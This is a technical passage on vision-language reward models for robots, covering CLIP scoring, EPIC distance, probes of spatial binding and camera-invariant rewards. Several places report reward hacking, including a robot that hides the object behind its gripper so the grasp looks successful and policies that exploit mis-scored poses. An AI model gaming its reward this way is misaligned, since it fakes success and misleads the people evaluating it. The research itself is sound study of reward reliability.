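In this example, regularization shrinks the effect of the mountain to a quarter and then to nothing. Real embeddings are less tidy, but the example counts against the most natural reading of the hill-shaped curve. The strong regularization that produced the curve also tends to remove what the goal and baseline sentences share, and both contain the word "mountain". One could test this directly by deleting the textured mountain from the images and scoring them again.

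To keep a feature in the reward, the user should leave it out of the baseline sentence or describe it differently there. Overshooting is also a risk because the fully regularized reward falls again once *t* passes 1, so an image at *t* = 1.5 scores the same as one at *t* = 0.5.

### Eight poses for a humanoid

The humanoid experiments had no formula for success. Rocamonde and colleagues gave a simulated robot eight goals, each described by a short phrase beginning "a humanoid robot", and trained it on the plain cosine reward without regularization. They trained with four random seeds per goal and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One of the authors then labelled 100 episodes, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of its 100 steps. The researchers acknowledge that this protocol is basic and might be biased.

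| Goal: "a humanoid robot ..." | Success rate |
|---|---|
| kneeling | 100% |
| seated down, meditating in the lotus position | 100% |
| standing up | 100% |
| standing up, with both arms raised | 100% |
| practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits | 100% |
| standing up with hands on hips | 64% |
| standing up, with its arms crossed | 0% |
| standing up on one leg | 0% |

All three goals below 100% combine standing with something else. That alone does not explain the failures, since standing with both arms raised worked every time. Rocamonde and colleagues explain the failures with hands on hips and crossed arms by noting that both poses look much like ordinary standing, and that the CLIP models of the time could not distinguish such small differences. The success with raised arms fits this explanation, because raised arms change the robot's outline far more than crossed arms do. For standing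 on one leg, they suspect a limitation of the simulator, where the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one of them very hard or even impossible.

There is no direct evidence for either explanation. The robot put its hands on its hips in 64 of 100 episodes, which would be odd if CLIP's score did not depend on the arms at all. The reward probably contained some information about that pose, though perhaps not enough to train it reliably. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same project, adds that the robot could briefly stand on one leg or cross its arms, but not competently. A robot could hold a pose for a quarter of every episode and still have a success rate of 0%.

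A reward plot could separate the explanations without more training. Researchers would set the robot's joints by hand, freeze it on one leg so that it need not balance, and compare its score with the score for the same robot on two feet. If the score is clearly higher on one leg, the reward captures the feature, and the failure comes from the physics or the training algorithm. If the scores are about equal, the problem is in the reward, whatever the shape of the feet. A similar test for the arms would move them gradually from the robot's sides to its chest, with the legs, camera and lighting fixed, and would also show whether the reward rises along the way or only at the end.

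Regularization did not fix the three failed goals. A strength of 0.2 gave results similar to no regularization, and higher strengths made them worse. One possible reason is that the baseline sentence was "a humanoid robot" for every pose. "A humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" differs from that baseline in standing as well as in the arms, so a robot that only stands may already have moved a long way towards the goal. Using "a humanoid robot standing up" as the baseline would leave the crossed arms as the main difference.

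The robot's success at kneeling can depend heavily on colours and camera angle, which have nothing to do with the pose. Rocamonde and colleagues got a success rate of 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours for the robot and its background raised it to 91%, and adding a fixed camera angled slightly down at the robot raised it to 100%. The goal sentence was the same in all three runs, so a failure in the first setting would have been poor evidence that CLIP cannot recognise kneeling. They did not report results for the new camera with the old colours, so we don't know how much the camera would have helped by itself.

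### EPIC distance

Plots work for one or two quantities at a time, but a humanoid has many joints. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore also used the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, a single number that measures how far a reward is from the true one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC to compare rewards without training a policy, since a policy can fail under a good reward or succeed under a bad one, as the robot with only one cube in front of it did.

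The calculation has two steps. The first removes added terms of the form γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), which leave the best policy unchanged. The second takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling a reward or adding a constant to it does not change the distance.

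For the humanoid, the true reward is a human label, 1 if the image shows the goal pose and 0 if it does not. Rocamonde and colleagues show that the first step then only subtracts a constant, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between the CLIP score and the label. If a fraction *p* of the images show the goal, that correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma_R}\,\bigl(\bar R_{\text{goal}} - \bar R_{\text{other}}\bigr)$$

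where σ_R is the standard deviation of the score and the bars denote averages. EPIC therefore measures how well the score separates goal images from the rest on average. It does not measure which features do the separating.

In the mountain car task, for example, one in twelve evenly spaced positions along the track is at or beyond the flag and is labelled a goal. A reward equal to the car's horizontal position has an EPIC distance of 0.51 from these labels, and a reward equal to its height has a distance of 0.50. The distances are almost the same, although the first reward penalises the run-up the car needs and the second encourages it.

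EPIC can also miss a rare mistake that a policy would find during training. Suppose that 100 labelled images contain 50 robots kneeling on both knees, which score 1, and 49 that are not kneeling, which score 0. The last image shows a robot on one knee, which the rater's rules count as a failure but which scores 1.1. The correlation between labels and scores is still 0.98, and the EPIC distance is only 0.11. A policy that maximises the score will still go down on one knee and stay there if it can. This example shows that Rocamonde and colleagues make too strong a claim when they write in their appendix that the quality of the best policy "depends entirely" on this correlation.

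Gleave and colleagues do prove a guarantee. Under the true reward *R*, the loss from following the learned reward's best policy instead of the true one's is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

For every transition, *K* must be at least the ratio of how often either policy makes it to how often it appears in the coverage distribution. In the kneeling example, the policy spends nearly all its time in a pose that makes up one image in a hundred, so *K* is at least about 100. With the humanoid experiments' discount factor of 0.95, the bound is more than 2,000. The largest possible loss is 20, so the theorem holds but rules nothing out. It becomes useful when the coverage distribution contains plenty of the states that the trained policies will visit, but those states aren't known before training.

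In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, argue that EPIC's original guarantee is too narrow because it compares only optimal policies, and that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case loss as they define it. EPIC also ignores the environment's dynamics by design, including the fact that the mountain car cannot drive straight to the flag. The STARC distances use the dynamics, and they tracked worst-case loss more closely in the paper's experiments. But they still need a true reward to compare against, and a small distance would not show whether the score depends on the hill or on the car's position in the image.

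The last humanoid experiment shows that this measure can improve without a matching improvement in training. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP models of increasing size on kneeling. The EPIC distance to the human labels shrank almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, but the success rate was 0% for the three smaller models and 100% for the largest, which was then the largest publicly available CLIP model. Each figure rests on two random seeds and a single pose because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, human evaluation was too expensive to repeat for the other poses.

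The choice of images may explain part of this mismatch. Rocamonde and colleagues took the labelled images from checkpoints of a training run that used the largest model. In preliminary experiments with smaller models, Lindner and colleagues saw behaviour that looked like reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score without doing the task. A run guided by the largest model would seldom produce poses that only a smaller model scores highly, so the labelled set would contain few examples of the mistakes that a policy trained on the smaller model would learn to make.

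## Checking whether position, relations and pairings are in the representation

If a reward gives a humanoid the same score for standing on one leg as on two, the image encoder may be producing nearly the same embedding for both poses, or the embeddings may differ in a direction that doesn't affect the score when they are compared with the goal sentence. A reward plot looks the same in both cases, but probes and ablations help to tell them apart by examining the inside of the model. The distinction matters because a designer would have to replace a poor encoder, but might fix a poor comparison with a small change to the formula.

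### What probes and ablations can prove

The simplest probes, which researchers train on the vectors of a frozen model, are linear. Such a probe multiplies each entry of the vector **z** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$\varphi(\mathbf z) = \mathbf w \cdot \mathbf z + b$$

A probe can distinguish two arrangements even when the cosine reward cannot. In the made-up embeddings that illustrated the reward, the red cube on the blue plate was (1, 2, 2) and the blue cube on the red plate was (2, 2, 1). A probe with weights (−1, 0, 1) and *b* = 0 returns 1 for the correct arrangement and −1 for the swapped one, but the dot product with the goal vector, (2, 1, 2), is 8 for both. The probe's weights were trained to separate the two arrangements, while the goal vector comes from a sentence and may point in a direction that does not separate them.

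A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information it can read, but not that the score depends on that information. The probe may also be detecting something that correlates with the feature instead of the feature itself. In one set of computer-generated images that Koishigarina and colleagues used, the animal on the left was always blue or covered in grass, and the animal on the right was always red or covered in stone. A probe for the lion's colour could do well on these images by detecting which side the lion was on, so they rendered a second set in which colour and position varied independently. Footage from a camera that filmed only one kind of scene could cause the same problem.

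Larger probes may memorise their training labels. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues check for this in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) by training the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it fits those just as well, its success with the true labels is weak evidence that the representation contains the information.

An ablation removes a component from a model, or replaces its output with something uninformative, and measures which abilities fail. A failure shows that the trained model depends on the component for that ability. But the component may not be enough by itself, and later layers may fail simply because the damage gives them inputs unlike any in their training. A good ablation study therefore also reports results for abilities that should survive.

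Activation patching is related to ablation but less disruptive. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) apply it to robot control models in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* They run the model once with the original instruction and once with an altered one. Then they repeat the altered run with one layer's vectors copied from the original run, and measure how much the output changes. In a reward model, one could copy vectors from a scene with a red cube into a scene with a blue cube and measure how far the score moves toward the red-cube scene's score.

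### Left and right in the early CLIP models

*ReCLIP* (Subramanian, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP's score on computer-generated scenes of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders. In one version, CLIP chose between two sentences for an image, such as "A blue sphere to the left of a red cylinder" and the same sentence with "right" in place of "left". In the other, it chose between two images for a single sentence, which is the comparison a reward makes. A control test had no spatial words, and the wrong option differed in one of the objects.

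| Choice | Spatial test | Control test |
|---|---|---|
| Between two sentences | 43–53% | 90–96% |
| Between two images | 49–52% | 94–97% |

The ranges cover six CLIP models of different designs and sizes. Guessing would score 50%, so the models recognised the objects but did no better than chance on the relations. With 227 image pairs, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the test rules out a reliable preference for the correct arrangement but not a slight one. Subramanian and colleagues worked around the problem by using CLIP to find each object separately, then comparing the centres of the bounding boxes with a simple rule.

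These models date from 2021 and 2022, and the result concerns only their scores. The image embeddings may have encoded the arrangement, with that information then lost in the comparison with the sentence.

### Pairings within images and within sentences

In 2025, Koishigarina and colleagues showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings both contain information about which colour belongs to which object. They made scenes with two objects of different shapes, each in one of eight colours, and trained one linear probe per shape to name its colour. On combinations absent from training, the probes were right 96% of the time for image embeddings and 100% for text embeddings. However, CLIP's similarity score chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time. In this sense, CLIP compares images with text as if each were a bag of words, an unordered collection of concepts.

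Random guessing among eight colours is right 12.5% of the time, but this baseline is too low for judging the probes. If an embedding recorded only which colours were present, a probe could still pick the right one half the time when the two colours differed and every time when they matched, or 56% overall. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to report the colours present without linking them to objects, and probes on those encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. The 96% for CLIP's image embeddings is well above all of these figures, while the result for text stands out less.

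A visual search test supports the image result. The scenes held many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also held one red sphere. Since every scene contained red things and spheres, only the pairing of colour and shape identified the target. Linear classifiers on the image embedding were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's own comparison with captions stayed at chance. When the task was to name every object's colour, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

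Huang and colleagues measured the loss in crowded scenes more precisely. Each image held 18 objects, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. They used a probe to predict which combinations were present and calculated how much of the uncertainty it could remove. The encoder was DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. Like CLIP, it produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each small patch.

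| Vectors | Probe | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Linear | 14% |
| Summary | Quadratic | 45% |
| Summary | Deep network | 49% |
| All patches | Attention with quadratic readout | 92% |

A quadratic probe can multiply a measure of "red" by a measure of "square", which a linear probe cannot do. The cosine score used as a reward is linear in the normalised image embedding, which was the assumption behind the argument about additive credits. No goal vector can therefore make the score use a pairing that appears only in products of two measures. The table also suggests that VLMs that pass all the patch vectors to a language model have an advantage, since those vectors still contain almost all the pairings.

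The figures in the table do not apply directly to CLIP. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with seven colours and seven shapes, using probes on the summary vector joined to the average of the patch vectors. They counted only the pairing information that the list of colours and shapes present could not explain. The probes recovered 48% of this information from CLIP and 42% from DINOv2.

### A linear correction and its limits

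If both embeddings contain the pairings, a small adjustment might bring them into line. Koishigarina and colleagues multiply the text embedding **t** by a matrix **A** before comparing it with the image embedding **x**:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf x \cdot \mathbf A\mathbf t$$

They call the method LABCLIP. The matrix **A** starts as the identity, which leaves the score unchanged. Training then raises the score of the correct caption and lowers the scores of the others in the batch, including copies with the colours swapped, while CLIP itself stays frozen. For the largest CLIP model they used, **A** has about 590,000 entries, compared with CLIP's 428 million parameters.

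In the made-up example, a matrix that turned the goal (2, 1, 2) into (1.5, 1, 2.5) would be enough to separate the correct arrangement from the swapped one. The dot products become 8.5 for the correct arrangement and 7.5 for the swapped one, so the cosines are 0.92 and 0.81 instead of both being 0.89. Finding one matrix that does this for every sentence is the hard part.

Koishigarina and colleagues trained one matrix for each set of synthetic images, and others on ordinary photo captions or on spatial captions. The pairing scores below are for choosing between a correct and a swapped caption. For the spatial tests, the middle column is for the matrix trained on captions from COCO, a large photo collection.

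| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP, trained on pairings | LABCLIP, trained on spatial captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (pairing) | 0.58 | 0.95 | – |
| Coloured animals (pairing) | 0.50 | 0.94 | – |
| What'sUp (spatial) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| COCO-Spatial | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GQA-Spatial | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

What'sUp shows the same objects in different arrangements. Each photograph has four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing scores 0.25. Training on pairings did not help with these prepositions, but training a matrix directly on spatial captions raised the score from 0.31 to 0.54. The frozen embeddings must therefore hold some information about the arrangement that CLIP's ordinary score does not use. The gain may partly reflect the style of the photographs, because the matrix was trained on one half of each test set and tested on the other. The rest of the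 information may be missing from the embeddings, or it may be present in a form that a matrix cannot extract.

Pairing training also raised accuracy on the relation part of ARO, a test built from captions of ordinary photographs, from 0.63 to 0.82, but this gain may partly reflect how plausible the captions are. A caption with its nouns swapped is often absurd whatever the picture shows, as in "the grass is eating the horse". If all image embeddings share a common component **m**, the score contains the term **m** · **At**, which depends only on the sentence, and the matrix can use it to give absurd captions lower scores. This would not improve a reward with a fixed goal sentence, because the term would be constant. The coloured shapes are better evidence, because "red cube and blue sphere" is no more plausible than "blue cube and red sphere".

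Two other results limit the method's use in a reward. The training scenes included every pairing of one colour with one shape, such as a brown cube, so only the combinations of two objects were new at test time. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained on an older data set that withheld some pairings entirely, accuracy was 1.3%, and fine-tuning the whole of CLIP had done no better. Training the correction on COCO captions also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object in a photograph, from 0.56 to 0.46. A robot reward depends on recognising the cube as well as its colour. Koishigarina and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected score.

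### How small models learn left and right

CLIP's failures on spatial words might come from its design or its training data. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, show that the design can learn at least one relation. They trained small models from scratch with CLIP's objective on toy images, each a row of ten pixels containing one or two objects. Each object is a single pixel with a number for its type, and a caption reads, for example, "17 is on the left of 19".

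With enough types of object in training, the models matched captions correctly even for pairs of objects they had never seen together. Increasing the variety of objects helped far more than increasing the variety of their positions. The models also learned the relation in small two-dimensional images, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%.

Yamamoto and colleagues then reduced the image encoder to a single attention layer to find out how it worked. Attention computes a weight for each pixel and uses these weights to average the pixels' vectors. If the weights did not depend on position, "17 left of 19" and "19 left of 17" would be very hard to tell apart. In the trained model, one part of the weight calculation combined the image content with the pixel's position and rose steadily from left to right.

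Suppose position adds 0.3 to an object's logit, which determines its attention weight, for each pixel further right, and object 19 gets 0.5 more than object 17 because of its type. If the objects are four pixels apart, the one on the right gets 1.2 more from position. Object 19's logit is therefore 1.7 higher when object 19 is on the right, and object 17's is 0.7 higher when object 17 is on the right. The right-hand object gets more attention in both cases, so the encoder can record the order.

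When Yamamoto and colleagues set the positional part to zero, accuracy fell to about 0.5. This is far above chance, since the model was choosing among about 250 captions. The model still found the right two objects but put them in the right order only half the time. Removing position from the vectors that the layer averages had the same effect, so the attention weights are necessary but not sufficient for telling left from right.

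The study is therefore evidence against a purely architectural explanation of CLIP's failures, at least for left and right. It does not show that the large CLIP models used in published rewards contain the same mechanism. Those models were trained on web captions, which rarely describe spatial relations, and naming the right objects is usually enough to match a caption to its picture.

### Removing the match between words and regions

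An ablation of a larger model also separates spatial relations from other features. *BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a frozen CLIP but compares the individual words of two candidate captions with the individual patches of an image. Its scorer computes a plan, a table of how strongly each word belongs to each patch. The weights for each word and each patch must add up to a fixed total, so a patch assigned to "cube" has less weight left for "plate".

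For the ablation, Song and colleagues kept these totals but removed the matching. Suppose the plan links "cube" to the left patch with a weight of 0.45 and to the right patch with 0.05, and does the reverse for "plate". Each word and each patch then has a total weight of 0.5. The ablated plan multiplies the totals, which makes all four weights 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The words and patches are as prominent as before, but the weights no longer indicate which word belongs to which patch.

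They ran the damaged scorer on eight kinds of caption pair. Accuracy fell by 4.7 to 14.3 percentage points on the four spatial kinds, but by at most 2.6 points on the other four, which replaced an object, replaced an attribute, swapped roles or added a negation. General damage is hard to reconcile with such a selective loss, which indicates that this scorer needs the matching for spatial arrangement and gets most of its answers about objects and attributes in other ways.

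These caption pairs resembled the scorer's training data, and the effect was much smaller on ARO, a public benchmark, where the ablation lowered accuracy on relations by 0.97 points and raised it on attributes by 0.88. On What'sUp, the intact scorer chose correctly for both arrangements of the same objects in only 17 of 410 cases, compared with 4 for plain CLIP. Reading the patches separately recovers a little of the spatial information, but far too little for a reward that has to tell "left of the plate" from "right of the plate".

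Evidence from single neurons is weaker. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) found neurons in CLIP that respond to several features, such as circles, squares and the colour pink. They propose that this overlap causes binding errors. Pairs of features that shared more neurons tended to lie closer together in the embedding space, but they call the correlation weak. They did not switch the neurons off to see whether the errors changed, so the overlap could be a by-product of something else.

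### Positions inside robot control models

Researchers have run more detailed probes on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026) examines one VLA, MolmoBot, in simulated houses. The researchers moved the gripper or the target object to known positions, recorded the model's internal vectors, and fitted linear probes to predict the three coordinates from those vectors. When tested in houses not used to fit them, the probes explained 92% of the variance in the gripper's position at layer 20 and 75% of the variance in the target's at layer 21.

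The same study also tested whether the model uses what it encodes. The researchers edited the part of the network that encodes the wrist's angle, giving the model a false reading. For each degree of false rotation, the model's next action turned the wrist about a third of a degree the other way, as a controller would to correct an error, which is evidence that the model uses the encoded angle.

Results differed for progress, the quantity closest to a reward. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a linear probe on another VLA, π0.5, to predict the share of an execution still remaining, and it explained 95% of the variance. But the estimate barely changed when they replaced "pear" with "apple" in the instruction "put the pear onto the plate" while the images still showed the pear. The probe's estimate evidently depended on the images and the arm rather than on which fruit the instruction named.

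They then trained another probe that included mismatched instructions, all labelled as no progress. It responded to the change of fruit but explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary executions. Because the true progress toward moving the apple was unknown, this probe shows only that the vectors reveal a mismatch between the instruction and the scene. Adding a false progress value to the model's vectors did not make its actions resemble those of a later stage, so the model did not appear to use the information in that form, even though it was easy to read.

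Wulff and Cangelosi found nearly the opposite pattern for direction words in GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. Replacing "left" with "right" barely changed the overall geometry of the internal vectors, but it had some of the largest effects of any instruction change on the predicted movement. The size of a shift in the representation is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

None of these results carries over directly to reward models, even those built on similar VLMs. A VLA has to locate the target to reach it, and an error of a few centimetres makes the grasp fail. A reward model can often fit its training labels from the motion of the arm or the stage of the video, without locating the target precisely. It also has to compare the object's position with the one the instruction specifies, so encoding the position is not enough. Training also changes what probes can read. Bhardwaj and colleagues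 could read progress from π0.5's underlying VLM before it was trained on any robot data, but much less accurately than from the robot-trained versions.

### Probes on reward models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a probe for position, spatial relations or pairings inside a trained vision-language reward model. *TOPReward* (2026) "probes" a VLM in a different sense, by using the probability it assigns to the task being complete as the reward. This does not test which features the reward depends on.

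Tools for such a test exist for reward models that grade text. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, uses the weights that turn a model's final vector into a score to measure how much each component of the model contributes to that score. A similar analysis could be applied to Robometer at the special progress tokens that Liang and colleagues insert between the video frames, because Robometer computes its score from the vectors at those tokens. The method would need some adapting, since Robometer averages over ten intervals of progress instead of taking a single dot product.

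Robometer's results give a reason to run this check. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared Robometer's success verdicts with the true outcomes of about 10,000 executions in each of four groups of simulated tasks. Robometer was nearly perfect on the group that varies the objects but did worse on the group that varies their layout. The paper suggests that Robometer's training data included tasks similar to those in the object group, so the gap may be unrelated to spatial relations.

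Probing Robometer in two places could narrow down the cause. Researchers would stage scenes that differ only in where a bowl stands, then try to read the bowl's position from the image vectors and from the progress tokens. If they can read it only from the image vectors, the model loses the position before it computes the score. If they can also read it from the progress tokens but the score is the same for both scenes, the fault is in the final step from token to score, and patching the tokens from one scene into the other would not change the score.

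## Separating the scene from the camera that films it

Moving a camera half a metre to the left changes where a bowl appears in the picture, even though the bowl has not moved. A reward computed from the picture may fail to distinguish a change in the camera from a change in the scene. The humanoid, for instance, learned to kneel more reliably after Rocamonde and colleagues changed its colours and the camera. A reward that depends on scene geometry, the spatial layout of the scene itself, should stay the same when only the camera moves and change when the relevant part of the layout changes.

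### What a single view leaves open

*Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) writes an image as *o* = *h*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the physical state and *c* describes the camera. The value of a state for the task depends only on *s*. Two images should therefore get the same value if they show the same state, both show what the task depends on, and the change of camera does not alter the meaning of the task. The second condition fails when a camera cannot see into a drawer that matters to the task, and Liang and colleagues test separately whether models withhold credit in such cases. The third fails when an instruction says to put a cup "on the left" and "left" means left in the picture.

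Different layouts can also look alike. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, give the example of a cube resting on another cube and a cube standing behind it. Suppose the cubes are 4 cm wide and the camera is 50 cm above the table, 1 m away horizontally. The centre of the upper cube is 6 cm above the table, while that of a cube on the table is at 2 cm. The second cube lies on the same line of sight if its horizontal distance from the camera is

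$$1\ \text{m} \times \frac{50-2}{50-6} \approx 1.09\ \text{m}$$

A cube 9 cm behind the stack therefore appears at the same point in the image, but it looks about 8% smaller, and the front cube hides its lower edge. A camera directly overhead would show the error.

Policies can learn to exploit such ambiguities. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a case from 2017 in which people judged a robot's attempts to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

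### The camera test and the layout test

The camera test scores the same state from several cameras. The layout test instead uses one camera to score several states. The table shows invented scores for four rewards on the two cube scenes, each filmed from the side and from overhead.

| What the reward depends on | On top, side | On top, overhead | Behind, side | Behind, overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
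| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The camera | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The cube's place in the image | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The layout | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A constant reward passes the camera test perfectly. A reward for the cube's position in the image also passes if the experimenter films only the successful scene, because its dependence on the camera shows up only when both cameras film the failure. The camera test therefore has to include failed states, and the layout test has to include pairs of layouts that look similar from the chosen camera.

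Real scores are never exactly constant, so it is useful to compare how much the score moves when the layout changes with how much it moves when the camera changes. For the reward in the last row, changing the layout moves the score by 0.4 and changing the camera does not move it. For the cube's place in the image, each change moves the score by 0.2 on average.

An early training method combined the two tests. *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) trains an encoder *f* on synchronised videos of the same scene. As *Multi-View Masked World Models for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023) describes it, each training example has an anchor image *a*, an image *p* of the same moment from another camera, and an image *n* from the anchor's camera at a distant time. With a margin *m*, the loss is

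$$\max\bigl(\lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + m,\; 0\bigr)$$

The loss reaches zero once *p* is closer to the anchor than *n* by at least the margin. But the arm has usually moved between the two moments, along with any objects it was handling, so an encoder could bring the loss to zero by recording the arm's pose and leaving out the objects.

### Separate codes for scene and view

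The clearest evidence that viewpoint dominates CLIP's embeddings comes from *MARVL*, which rendered five of Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks from three viewpoints each. It then plotted the image embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. The embeddings grouped by viewpoint rather than by task.

This plot shows the embeddings, not the score. The jumps in the raw reward mentioned earlier are more direct evidence of how the camera affects the score, because they occurred when the researchers switched the camera at random every five steps during a correct execution.

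*MARVL* tries to remove the viewpoint before computing the reward. The researchers collected 500 images by rendering scenes from random executions with several cameras. Two encoders, both starting from CLIP, turn each image into a scene code and a view code. A decoder must then generate an image from one scene code and one view code.

The training signal comes from swapping codes between images. Suppose one image shows a half-open drawer from the left and another shows a door from the right. The decoder receives the drawer's scene code and the door's view code and has to draw the half-open drawer from the right. Since the view code comes from an image of a door, the information about the drawer has to come from the scene code.

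Three further terms in the loss support this separation:

- Replacing a scene code with one from another view of the same scene, or a view code with one from another scene under the same view, should leave the drawing unchanged.
- Scene codes of the same scene should have a cosine similarity close to 1, as should view codes of the same viewpoint.
- The scene code should still match the sentence for its task, so that the encoder keeps its connection to language.

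Without the drawing task and the match with language, an encoder could satisfy the similarity term by giving every scene the same code. The drawing task gives some reason to expect that scene codes contain the layout. However, it penalises errors across the whole image, and a cube 10 pixels wide covers only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, so misplacing the cube may increase the penalty very little.

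After training, the researchers discard the view encoder and split each task into stages, each with a sentence and a goal image. Subtracting the starting image's embedding from the goal image's embedding gives a task direction **d**. Any later image's embedding differs from the starting one by *c***d** + **ε**, where *c* is the progress along **d** and **ε** is perpendicular to it. The projection keeps *c***d** and multiplies **ε** by 1 − α. For example, if the first coordinate lies along **d**, their setting of α = 0.8 turns a displacement of (0.5, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.08). The reward then compares the result with a sentence embedding projected in a similar way.

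This step resembles goal-baseline regularization, except that images set the direction on the visual side. It has the same weakness of shrinking any task feature outside the direction. It also cannot remove a camera effect along **d**. If bumping the camera adds 0.2 to the first entry, the projection counts the whole 0.2 as progress, so the scene encoder has to remove such effects beforehand.

*MARVL* trained policies on eight Meta-World tasks with five random seeds each. These policies learned faster and succeeded more often than policies trained with three earlier methods, two of which use vision-language rewards. They matched policies trained with the simulator's hand-written reward on tasks such as pressing a button and did better on pushing an object and opening a door. The *MARVL* policies also received the true success signal and took the simulator's state as input instead of camera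 images, so the vision-language score only had to guide exploration.

Removing the scene and view codes made performance worse. Removing the projection or the division into stages slowed learning but did not lower the final success rate. Policies also learned well under each of three camera settings on two tasks. This last result is weaker evidence of viewpoint invariance than it appears, because if the camera stays put throughout a run, a reward that is 0.3 higher from one viewpoint than from another can still rank that run's states correctly.

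If the camera did not move during training, confusion between viewpoints cannot directly explain why the original encoder did worse in the ablation. The fine-tuning may have helped by making the encoder more sensitive to the arm and the objects, or by adapting it to simulated robots. Adaptation to Meta-World's appearance is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the fine-tuned encoder also worked without further training in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot, where the original encoder did much worse.

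After fine-tuning, the embeddings clustered by task, but this doesn't show what the scene code contains either, because the tasks involve different objects. An encoder could produce those clusters by recognising a drawer or a window, without recording how far either is open.

### Telling the model where the camera is

A designer can give the model the viewpoint as an input instead of discarding it, since models may not work it out by themselves. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) kept the content of videos fixed while panning, tilting or zooming the camera, and found that models struggled to name even these basic motions. A model that cannot recognise camera motion may mistake it for movement in the scene.

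Tu and colleagues add camera information to Robometer, the pretrained progress reward model described earlier. They divide each image into an 8 by 8 grid. For every cell they calculate the line in space along which the camera sees it, using the camera's known position, direction and lens. If **c** is the camera's position and **d** is now the direction of the line, scaled to length 1, six numbers describe the line:

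$$\mathbf r = (\mathbf d,\ \mathbf c \times \mathbf d)$$

The second part, called the moment, distinguishes parallel lines. A camera 1 m above the origin that looks along the *x*-axis has direction (1, 0, 0) and moment (0, 1, 0). Raising it to 2 m leaves the direction unchanged but doubles the moment.

A small network turns the six numbers into a vector and adds it to the cell's visual vector. The rays also adjust the attention calculation in three of the model's later layers. Neither addition has an effect at the start, so training begins from Robometer's original behaviour. Tu and colleagues keep the original weights fixed and train the additions, small correction matrices and the part that outputs progress. They train a separate model for each task.

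With two cameras, the frames enter as one sequence that alternates between the views. Robometer normally lets each part of the sequence use only earlier parts, so the second camera's frame could use the first's but not the reverse. Tu and colleagues let frames from the same moment use each other, while still blocking later moments. The model then gives one progress estimate based on both views.

They tested four simulated tasks, with progress labels calculated from the simulator's state. The executions included successes, failures and recoveries from mistakes. Some of the failures had no progress labels and did not count towards the error. The table shows the average absolute error, on a progress scale from 0 to 1, for cameras at angles far outside the training range. A second camera always stayed in a standard position.

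| Task | Original Robometer, views averaged | Fine-tuned without rays, views averaged | AnyviewMeter, views combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.190 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.234 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack two cubes | 0.293 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.149 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Across all groups of cameras, the error was 41–69% lower than with the averaged predictions of the model fine-tuned without rays. Averaging combines views poorly when one camera captures much less than the other. With the original Robometer, the best single camera reached a correlation of 0.79, but averaging its predictions with those from the worst camera lowered this to 0.43.

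Most of the improvement comes from using both views together rather than from the camera rays. For picking up a cube, processing both views in one sequence lowered the error from 0.101 to 0.049 without rays. Giving each view full access to the other, along with longer training, lowered it to 0.037, and adding the rays lowered it to 0.034. Much of the gain may come from supplying missing evidence rather than from resolving confusion between viewpoint and layout, because a second view can reveal a cube that the arm hides from the first.

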